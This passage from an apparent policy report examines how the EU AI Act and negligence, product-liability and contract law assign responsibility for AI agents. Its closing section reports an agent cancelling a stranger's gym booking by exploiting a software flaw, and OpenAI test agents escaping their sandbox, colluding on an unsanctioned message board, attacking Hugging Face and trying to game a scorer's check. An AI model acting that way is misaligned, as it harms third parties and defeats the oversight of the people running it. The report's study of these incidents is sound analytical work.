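The test also depends on someone making an identifiable change. An agent that can discover tools through a protocol such as MCP may start using one that neither the firm nor the employer chose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which examines the boundary between adaptation the provider anticipated and substantial modification, concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start by listing all of an agent's external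 actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The software firm would need much of this information to show which changes it had planned.

Model updates are another difficulty, because a change by the model developer may make the agent rank applicants differently even though neither the software firm nor the employer has changed the agent. Article 25 applies to any "third-party" that modifies a system, which could in theory make the model developer responsible for a recruitment agent it has never seen. A more plausible reading is that the software firm remains the provider and must deal with the effects of the update. Its written agreement with the model developer should therefore require notice of updates.

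### Agents without a single purpose

Suppose the warehouse operator never buys the recruitment agent. Instead, its personnel manager uploads the 400 applications to a general office assistant, which the vendor advertises for email and research, and asks it for the best ten.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends and describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 25 expressly covers changes to the purpose of general-purpose systems. On one reading, the manager's request therefore makes the warehouse operator the provider of a high-risk system. The operator would then have to assess and document software whose workings it can't inspect.

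On another reading, only the provider can set or change the intended purpose, so the manager has misused the assistant without modifying it. Nobody would then have the high-risk duties for a decision affecting 400 people. The first reading seems closer to the text, since the rule on changed purposes would rarely apply under the second. But few employers would expect to take on a provider's duties by typing a request.

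If the assistant's vendor clearly specifies that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, it doesn't have to help a customer who does so anyway. The warehouse operator could then have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the vendor's help. The recruitment firm can't rely on this exception because the agent it sold was already high-risk.

The Commission has begun to address agents, but not this gap in detail. In its FAQ, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them. An agent's underlying model may count as posing systemic risk partly because of its autonomy or tool use. The Commission calls its thinking preliminary, and the AI Office is seeking contractors to help evaluate agents' safety and security.

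In May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline, the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the resulting duties is to follow. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes intended purpose decisive and assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole. That should prevent the recruitment firm from splitting its agent into a reader, a scorer and a scheduler, then calling each one a narrow procedural tool. The draft doesn't help much with the office assistant, because hiring isn't part of its stated purpose. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

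### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act requires suitable accuracy, logging and oversight without specifying how to achieve them. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The Commission asks a European standards body to write one, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Using a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in another way that it complies.

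The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work by consensus, much like ISO and IEC. EU officials attend their AI committee's meetings but don't write the standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Outsiders have found the work hard to follow. In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

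In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's quality management system, which is the set of internal procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. The software firm can use the standard to show that it has proper testing procedures, but there is still no harmonised standard for how accurate the recruitment agent should be.

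The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to apply. Duties for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers argued that missing standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

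The postponement is understandable, because a firm that guessed at the requirements might have had to rebuild its agent when the standards appeared. But job applicants must wait another 16 months for the protections, while agents keep improving quickly.

Some duties already apply, including the transparency rules that took effect on 2 August (Angene, 2026, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*). For example, if the recruitment agent interviews people by chat, the software firm must design it so that applicants know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

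### How quickly the rules can change

The Act can change in several ways, and the quickest ones leave its legal roles alone.

| Means | What it can change | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | How authorities interpret the Act | The draft on high-risk systems came over three months late |
| Code of practice | How model providers can show compliance | About ten months for the first code on general-purpose models |
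| Delegated act | The high-risk list, its exemptions and the information owed to firms building on models | Three months for Parliament or the Council to object, extendable by three more, after drafting |
| Harmonised standard | Technical ways to meet the requirements | Nearly three and a half years from request to legal effect for the first |
| Amending law | Anything, including the roles | About eight months from proposal to entry into force for the Omnibus |

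Delegated acts are the most useful of these for agents. Parliament and the Council have authorised the Commission to use them to amend specified parts of the Act. When deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. It could also add items, such as error rates on agent tasks, to the minimum information that model providers must give firms like the recruitment company.

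However, the Commission can add uses only within the areas already listed in Annex III, such as employment and education. Adding shopping assistants would require new legislation, even if they began to cause large losses, and so would redefining "provider" or "substantial modification".

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider each year whether the high-risk list needs changing, and must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews only produce reports or proposals, so they can't by themselves give anyone a new duty.

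The Omnibus mainly postponed duties, but it also banned "nudification" apps and strengthened the new provider's right to receive help. It shows that the EU can legislate faster than it can write some of its standards, although the original Act took more than three years from proposal to publication.

For models, the Commission relies on a code of practice and had not requested any harmonised standards by October 2026. A developer can use the code to show compliance, but the code doesn't give it a presumption of conformity. However, the drafters of a code can revise it without waiting for a standards committee.

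### Whether fixed roles suit agents

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, assessed the Act fairly favourably in its 2025 report on how it applies to agents. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), which presents the report, describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added software that lets it act. The Act has separate rules for the model and for the resulting system, so it can place duties on each company in the supply chain. The report matches measures for governing agents to particular articles of the Act.

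Assigning duties by legal role has considerable advantages in the case of the recruitment agent. Before signing a contract, the warehouse operator can find out what the software firm must do, and the firm is legally entitled to information from the model developer. A large company generally can't escape its duties to regulators by stating in its terms that the customer is responsible for everything. A high-risk system also has a provider by definition, which avoids some of the situations in which Nguyen and colleagues found that nobody could be held to account.

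Critics reply that the roles fit a finished product with a stated purpose. The University of Luxembourg argues that European regulation assumes AI is predictable and bounded like other software, whereas agents take initiative. Gardhouse and Oueslati, two researchers at The Future Society itself, have since become more critical. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, they point to harms that arise only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. The code of practice recognises such risks but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them.

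Applicants' agents could cause such a problem in recruitment. They might rewrite each application many times to suit the ranking agent, until the shortlist reflected the quality of the applicants' software more than their experience. This could happen even if every application were truthful and every ranking reasonable. The applicants have no duties as deployers because they use their agents for personal purposes.

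The Act makes the software firm responsible for part of this problem. The firm's risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include behaviour resulting from interaction with other AI systems. The firm should therefore test how its agent responds to applications that other agents have written. But it can't control those agents, and their developers may have no corresponding duty.

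The critics are most persuasive about general-purpose agents, whose vendors can disclaim high-risk uses while selling a product that performs them well. Their objection is weaker for an agent built for one job, where most of the uncertainty is about later changes. The firm's instructions must already describe the changes it planned for during the conformity assessment. In its forthcoming guidance on duties, the Commission could clarify that this description should name the tools and permissions covered. The warehouse operator would then know, before connecting the web search, that doing so would make it a provider.

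## How liability law uses accepted practice to assign losses

Fines for breaking the AI Act go to the state, so a person harmed by an agent usually has to sue to recover anything. The most common claim is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss by that failure. Accepted practice matters most when a court decides whether the company took reasonable care, because the court will look at what similar companies do. A company may therefore have to pay damages for omitting a precaution that no statute requires.

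Suppose a landlord uses an agent to run the heating in a block of flats. During a cold week, the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat to save money. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $100,000 of damage to the flat below. The landlord is the deployer, and the neighbour downstairs is a third party who never agreed to rely on an agent.

### When a precaution is due

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare the burden with the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

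If each landlord has a 2% chance of such a flood every year, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Having a person approve any decision to turn off the heating costs $500 a year and removes three-quarters of the risk, which prevents $1,500 of expected loss. A landlord who leaves out this approval step is negligent under the formula because the step costs less than the loss it prevents.

Courts rarely have figures like these, but common practice partly substitutes for them. If most landlords pay for an approval step, it is probably both affordable and effective. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*. The court admitted evidence of custom because custom reflects the experience of many people and shows that a precaution is practical.

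### Two precautions against one loss

The model developer could also help prevent the flood by training the model to account for frost before it turns off the heating. Suppose this training costs the developer $200 a year for each landlord and halves whatever risk remains.

| Precautions | Yearly chance of a flood | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
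| Developer's fix | 1% | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |
| Landlord's approval step | 0.5% | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Both | 0.25% | $250 | $700 | $950 |

Each precaution is worth taking even when the other is in place. Once the developer has made the fix, the approval step costs $500 and prevents another $750 of expected loss. Once the landlord has added the approval step, the fix costs $200 and prevents another $250.

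If the law puts the whole loss on landlords, they will add the approval step, but the developer has no reason to spend the $200. With 10,000 landlords, there will be about 50 floods a year instead of 25. If the developer bears the whole loss, landlords have no reason to pay for approval, and there will be about 100 floods a year.

Splitting the loss in fixed shares doesn't solve the problem. The developer will make the fix only if it bears at least 80% of the loss, since $200 is 80% of $250. The landlord will add the approval step only if its own share is at least two-thirds, since $500 is two-thirds of $750. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no split can give both parties enough of the loss to make them act.

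A contract could restore the developer's incentive to make the fix. A landlord who bears the whole loss would gain by paying the developer up to $250 for it. But the joint gain is only $50 per landlord, which an hour of negotiation could use up. Each landlord would also prefer the others to pay, because a fix made for one customer improves the model for all of them.

Negligence law can give both parties a reason to act, because each pays for the harm its own carelessness causes. A developer that skips the fix faces $250 in expected damages, and a landlord who skips the approval step faces $750, so both are better off taking care. The baseline Shavit and colleagues proposed for each party relies on the same logic.

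This works less well when the cause is hard to prove. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the loss. The approval step would have prevented three in four floods, which meets that test. The developer's fix would have prevented one in two, which falls just short, so on the statistics alone the developer would never have to pay. To hold the developer liable, the neighbour would need logs showing why the agent turned off the heating that time.

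Negligence law also leaves some people without compensation. Even when the developer and the landlords all take care, about 25 floods still happen each year, and the neighbours bear those losses because nobody was negligent.

### What happens when common practice falls behind

The leading case on common practice is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts by radio, and four other tows had taken shelter. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the crews' own sets were not working. Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios.

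Fifteen years before he set out his formula, Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and would have warned the crews in time. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent enough, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An industry's usual practice is evidence of what care requires, but courts decide whether it is adequate.

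Hand's broadest statements went further than the case required. There was no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so he could hold just that the cautious owners were right. Later judges have applied the principle where custom was clearer. In 1974, Washington's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, even though standard practice did not require the test for people under 40. In 2013, another federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

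In *The T.J. Hooper*, the barge owner was also careless, since the barges' pumps had failed. The cargo owners could therefore recover from both the barge owner and the tug owner, and the tug owner had to pay half of the barge owner's loss.

Following an outdated standard may therefore not protect a deployer from liability. Suppose a monitoring service appears that costs each landlord $100 a year and halves the risk left by the other two precautions. It prevents $125 of expected loss, so under Hand's formula landlords should buy it as soon as they reasonably can. A standards committee might take three years to add it. Until then, meeting the standard is some evidence of care, but a court may still find a landlord without the service negligent.

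A standard can even help the person suing. AIUC-1 lists a stop button as optional. If a certified agent without one caused the flood, the landlord could cite the certificate in defence, but the neighbour could use the standard as evidence that the industry knew about stop buttons and considered them practical.

*Trimarco* extends this reasoning to equipment already in use. In 1976, a tenant suffered severe cuts when a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered. Landlords had commonly used safety glass in new shower enclosures for years, but this door was older. The court held that a jury could decide whether the door, though once acceptable, had become unreasonably dangerous now that safety glass was cheap and widely used.

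This suggests an answer to whether an agent already in use must meet a new baseline, which Shavit and colleagues left open. A jury may decide that it must, even if no regulator has said so. The court in *Trimarco* ordered a new trial because the jury had heard about a safety-glass statute that covered only new installations, but the tenant could still rely on custom. By the same reasoning, a grace period in a statute or certification scheme may not protect a deployer from negligence claims.

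The drawback is that a deployer can't know in advance whether a court will consider its precautions adequate, and jurors who have seen photographs of a flooded home may overestimate how predictable the flood was. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to keep improving their precautions, but also a reason to want a fixed list that guarantees protection from liability.

### Who answers for the machine

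Before a court can ask whether a company took enough care, it has to decide whether the company is responsible for what its software did. This question arose in the dispute over the Air Canada chatbot's advice on bereavement fares, which Shavit used as an example. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

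The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Another page on the website gave the correct rule, but the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it from liability.

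*Moffatt* is less helpful on what a careful company should do, because Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot and the tribunal did not consider industry practice. The decision is a useful warning, but Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court and that courts don't have to follow it.

Companies also can't safely rely on the law about human employees to avoid liability for AI agents. An employer is generally not liable when an employee goes off "on a frolic of their own", as the Australian law firm Mallesons explains in *Agentic AI*. But an AI agent is an IT system, not an employee or an agent in the legal sense, so the firm advises organisations to assume they will be liable for what it does.

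California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The prohibition is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

Under the statute, a claimant must still prove their case, and defendants can dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. Neither the landlord nor the developer could blame the agent, but the landlord could still blame the developer for a model that ignored frost, and the developer could blame the landlord for giving the model control of the heating without an approval step.

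A developer who is barred from arguing that the agent acted on its own might argue instead that nobody could have foreseen this particular decision, which is close to the same defence. That argument is weaker if a court asks only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Gray Swan's tests already include an agent that deleted another team's file to free up space, and turning off the heating to save money is a similar mistake.

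### The EU's rules on defective products

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As of 5 December, the 1985 directive still governs, and it will continue to cover products placed on the market before 9 December.

Under the revised directive, liability is strict, so the injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, including cloud-based AI systems. The neighbour could therefore claim against the company that made the heating agent, and also against the model developer if the model was a defective component. If both were liable, each would be liable for the full amount, and they would have to settle their shares between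 themselves. No contract term can reduce what they owe the neighbour.

The landlord only uses the agent, so the landlord is not liable as a manufacturer. The neighbour would have to sue the landlord under national law, usually for negligence. A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become its manufacturer, much as it can become a provider under the AI Act.

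Accepted practice still matters, although less directly. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes it is defective. The court does not presume a product is free of defects because the manufacturer followed a voluntary standard.

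Under the directive, a manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. It is no defence that other companies also missed it, a rule that resembles *The T.J. Hooper*. But the directive differs from *Trimarco* in that a product does not become defective merely because someone later sells a better one. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

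The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the user whose assistant bought a ticket to Japan. It also doesn't cover discrimination by itself, so it wouldn't compensate the rejected applicants in the recruitment example.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents involving agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the directive.

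### The SAFE AI Act draft

Three members of the US House of Representatives released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It remains a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

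A law like this would help the neighbour, who may not know which model the landlord's agent uses, by giving them a claim against a company able to pay. Much would depend on the meaning of "unintended". If the landlord told the agent to cut heating bills wherever possible, the developer could argue that the landlord wanted it to turn off the heating in an empty flat.

The effect would also depend on whether landlords remained liable for their own carelessness. In the two-party example, making the developer solely responsible leads to 100 floods a year, the worst result of any rule considered. Developer liability would work much better if it were added to deployers' existing duties.

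Other members of Congress have proposed narrower laws. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care.

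### How contracts move the loss

Whatever the law says, developers and deployers can reallocate much of the cost between themselves. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, in force when the company published its white paper, contained three clauses that did this:

- OpenAI supplied its services "as is", without promising that they would be free of errors.
- The customer agreed to compensate OpenAI for third parties' claims related to the customer's own applications.
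- With exceptions such as gross negligence, neither side's liability could exceed what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

Suppose the landlord contracts directly with a developer on these terms and pays $3,000 a year for the model. After compensating the neighbour, the landlord could recover at most $3,000 from the developer, unless an exception applied. With the approval step in place, the fix would then save the developer an average of $7.50 a year, but it would cost $200.

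The second clause matters most if the neighbour can sue the developer directly. The developer would pay the neighbour and then claim the money back from the landlord. A statute that makes developers liable could therefore leave their incentives almost unchanged. Legislators who want to change those incentives need to decide whether to allow such clauses, at least when the developer was careless.

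Individual users had little more protection. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told them to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate, and capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 for an unwanted flight to Tokyo, although consumer law in some countries may override the cap.

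A developer has good reasons to limit its liability. It can't easily price unlimited risk when it doesn't know whether a customer's agent will book meetings or run a boiler. But developers accept some risks when enough customers insist. In the same 2023 terms, OpenAI promised to compensate business customers for certain intellectual property claims. A large group of landlords could ask for a similar promise covering failures that the developer found in testing but didn't disclose. A small landlord would have to rely on competition between developers, or on the law.

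### Fault, insurance or a safe harbour

Supporters of fault-based liability want companies to pay for harm caused by carelessness, but not for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. This rewards each party for taking precautions without penalising a careful company for offering a useful agent. The AI LEAD Act's findings, reproduced by Congress.wiki, make the related argument that a federal liability law would encourage safety and give developers and deployers more certainty. Critics worry about the cost even of fault-based liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

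In a fault-based system, the main burden falls on the people who suffer the harm. The neighbour has to find out how the agent worked, pay experts and prove that a reasonable company would have done better. Landlords also don't pay for floods that happen even when everyone takes care, so they have too little reason to consider whether the heating needs an agent at all.

Supporters of strict liability reply that companies that profit from a risky product should pay for the damage it does. In Stanciuc's report, a Green member of the European Parliament says, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Under strict liability, a court also does not have to decide how often a person should approve an agent's actions.

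Liability still requires a defendant with money. A landlord whose only asset is $20,000 can't lose more than that. With the developer's fix, the approval step saves this landlord an average of $150 a year and costs $500, so the landlord has little reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the neighbour got paid, and an insurer could charge less to landlords who use an approval step. But insurers have little claims data to set prices with, and a mandate could shut small deployers out of the market if nobody offered them affordable cover.

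Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people harmed while an insured car is driving itself, and they don't need to prove fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can also limit cover for an owner who failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

The same arrangement would suit the heating agent. The landlord's insurer would pay the neighbour promptly and then claim from the developer if the missing fix had caused the flood. Unlike most neighbours, an insurer can afford to analyse the logs. Each party would still have a reason to take care, as long as the landlord's premium depended on the approval step and the contract didn't pass the developer's share back to the landlord.

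A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would give developers a conditional liability shield and require them to publish information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Supporters see this as a fair exchange because developers can predict their legal risk, and professionals who use the models get the information they need to judge when to trust them. A safe harbour tied to a standard would also give companies a strong reason to adopt that standard, which they often lack when standards are voluntary.

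Protection could outlast the standard's usefulness. A landlord who followed an approved list could ignore the $100 monitor until someone added it to the list, because a court could no longer apply *The T.J. Hooper*. Whoever controls the list would also gain considerable power. If an AIUC-1 certificate gave immunity, a company that sells insurance against agents' mistakes would help decide who could sue over those mistakes.

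The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that uses liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket safe harbour. The paper describes this backstop as the hardest part of the framework to define.

Since 2018, Ohio law has given a business sued over a data breach a defence against certain claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework's owner publishes a revision, the business has a year to conform to the new version or lose the defence.

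AI agents change a lot in a year, so a safe harbour for them would need shorter deadlines for changes that are quick to make. Legislators could also presume that companies following a current standard took reasonable care, instead of giving them immunity. Someone harmed by an agent could then rebut that presumption by showing that a cheap, available precaution would have prevented the harm.

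## Two incidents of 2026 and who could have prevented them

In 2026 an AI agent in Australia removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The break-in led to state investigations and a lawsuit from California. In both cases, the person or company harmed had no part in setting up the agents.

### The gym booking

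Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda, describes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* how he built a bot to book popular gym classes because he was tired of competing for places. The bot used the open-source agent OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent found that the booking software did not enforce its limit on how far ahead customers could book, and reserved classes several weeks past that limit, according to Fox News. Later, Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The software also did not check whether customers were cancelling their own reservations. The agent tested this weakness by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird up to third but did not get him into the class. He immediately asked the agent to undo the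 cancellation, but it couldn't.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates these events to 30 April 2026. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported them on 10 August. Most of the public evidence comes from Bird, whose employer sells AI products. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that this made many readers sceptical. The company behind the booking software declined to discuss its security.

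If Bird's account is right, four parties could have prevented the cancellation. Bird was both user and deployer, since he built the bot and gave it its goal.

| Party | What it could have done | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | Approved every change to a reservation, or let the agent use only ordinary booking functions | Human approval; limits on actions |
| OpenClaw's developers | Required approval by default for actions that affect other people | Human approval |
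| Anthropic | Trained the model not to exploit flaws at a stranger's expense | Default behaviour |
| Booking software company | Checked that customers cancel only their own reservations | Ordinary web security |

No standard for agents required any of them to take these steps. Singapore's framework, AIUC-1 and the Five Eyes guide are all voluntary, and the guide appeared only on 1 May, a day after the date in the database. Bird would not be a deployer under the EU AI Act even if it applied in Australia, because his use was personal.

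Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* questions how Bird could have used the agent more responsibly, since companies constantly advertise agents for making bookings. That is a fair defence of Bird as a user, but he was also the deployer. He could have connected the agent to a small program that can only book classes within the permitted dates, so that the agent had no way to cancel another customer's booking.

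Least privilege in its usual form would not have been enough. Bird had no right to cancel other people's places, so he had no such permission to withhold from the agent, but the booking software accidentally let him cancel them anyway. The limit therefore had to apply to the requests the agent could send, regardless of what the website would accept.

An approval step would have worked if the request had identified whose place the agent was about to cancel. The agent removed a stranger from the list without asking Bird. When he later asked it to draft an email reporting the flaws, which was less risky, it sent him the draft for approval.

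Anthropic had some warning that the model might behave like this. In February, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails and taken risky actions without permission in the company's tests. Publishing those results was useful to deployers who read safety reports, but someone who wants to book a Pilates class is unlikely to read them.

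Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any software for running agents, and that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse to behave this way. If he is right, Anthropic was mainly responsible for supplying the missing default. This case is easier than the missing shopping defaults that Shavit and colleagues puzzled over, because any agent that uses other people's systems, not just one dealing with gyms, needs a rule against cancelling strangers' reservations.

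Other warnings about OpenClaw concerned attackers. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* describes prompt injection and unencrypted login details, both of which help an attacker take over an agent or steal its credentials. Bird's agent was working for him when it caused the harm, and nobody had taken it over.

The booking company had the simplest remedy, which was to check who owned the reservation. That would have stopped the cancellation whether the request came from an AI agent or a dishonest person. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that the AI had merely found an existing weakness faster than a person would. Deployers still need checks on their agents, though, because they can't rely on other companies' websites being secure.

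### The Australian agency's advice

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded the day after the ABC's report. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve what agents do, particularly when other users or outside services are involved. It told online services to expect agents that find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale. It advised companies that develop software to scan it for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication.

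Booking a gym class is a low-risk, non-sensitive task, so ASD's first recommendation would have let Bird go ahead, but its recommendation on approval would probably have prevented the harm. Sorting tasks by risk can fail because an agent able to find security flaws can turn a harmless task into a harmful one. A better test would also consider which systems the agent can reach and who else uses them.

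The recommendation on authentication also fits the incident poorly. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and this agent was acting for a genuine customer. The booking software lacked authorisation checks, which determine what that customer may do. ASD gave no specific advice to companies that train models, although a model's default behaviour could have protected every gym whose software had the same flaw.

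Liability law would add little here. The person who lost their place on the waiting list might have a claim in principle, but the place is worth far less than a lawsuit would cost. Precautions against losses this small have to be taken beforehand.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what they could really do. It confined the agents to an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

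Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it disclosed an automated campaign of more than 17,000 actions, which it compared with the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

Accounts differ on how long the campaign lasted. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) says Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. California says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The longer period may include the escape from OpenAI's test environment.

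The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had neither authorised nor intended to be possible. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Some joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

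OpenAI at first said that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately, and they were trying to get past that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never implemented it.

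The investigation has important limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. There was too much material for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

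They also did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or earlier incidents during training. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they don't establish whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

### One company in three roles

OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment and started the agents, so it was the model developer, the deployer and the user. That removes the usual dispute over which party should have acted, and the problem of a deployer that can't inspect its supplier's model.

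But dividing the roles between companies can add outside checks. A deployer may test a developer's model, a customer may complain, and an auditor may ask for logs. None of this has to happen when a company uses its own unreleased model internally. In July, the first effective outside check on OpenAI's test came from the victim's security team.

Several of the 2023 practices called for action by OpenAI. Testing for suitability should have covered the test itself, including whether the tasks were possible. Limits on the agents should have kept them from communicating with each other and reaching the internet. A monitor should have flagged tens of thousands of messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI also needed to stop the agents once they misbehaved, but it had to notice the misbehavior first. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time on 12 July, and Wijk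 and colleagues don't know why.

Attributability did not help Hugging Face, because it had no chance to demand an identifier. An agreed emergency contact at each developer, and a duty on developers to check promptly whether their own agents are behind a reported attack, would have been more useful than a digital certificate.

Hugging Face might have made itself harder to break into, but it had no say in the test and no warning of it. It also had no contract with OpenAI covering the test's risks. This helps Hugging Face in one respect, because a clause in OpenAI's terms capping its liability to customers would not limit a claim from a company that had not agreed to those terms. Under the 2023 white paper's accountability principle, OpenAI is the obvious party to answer for the harm. The gym's software company, by contrast, was dealing with a customer's agent and could have set terms for using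 its service.

### Rules for a developer's own tests

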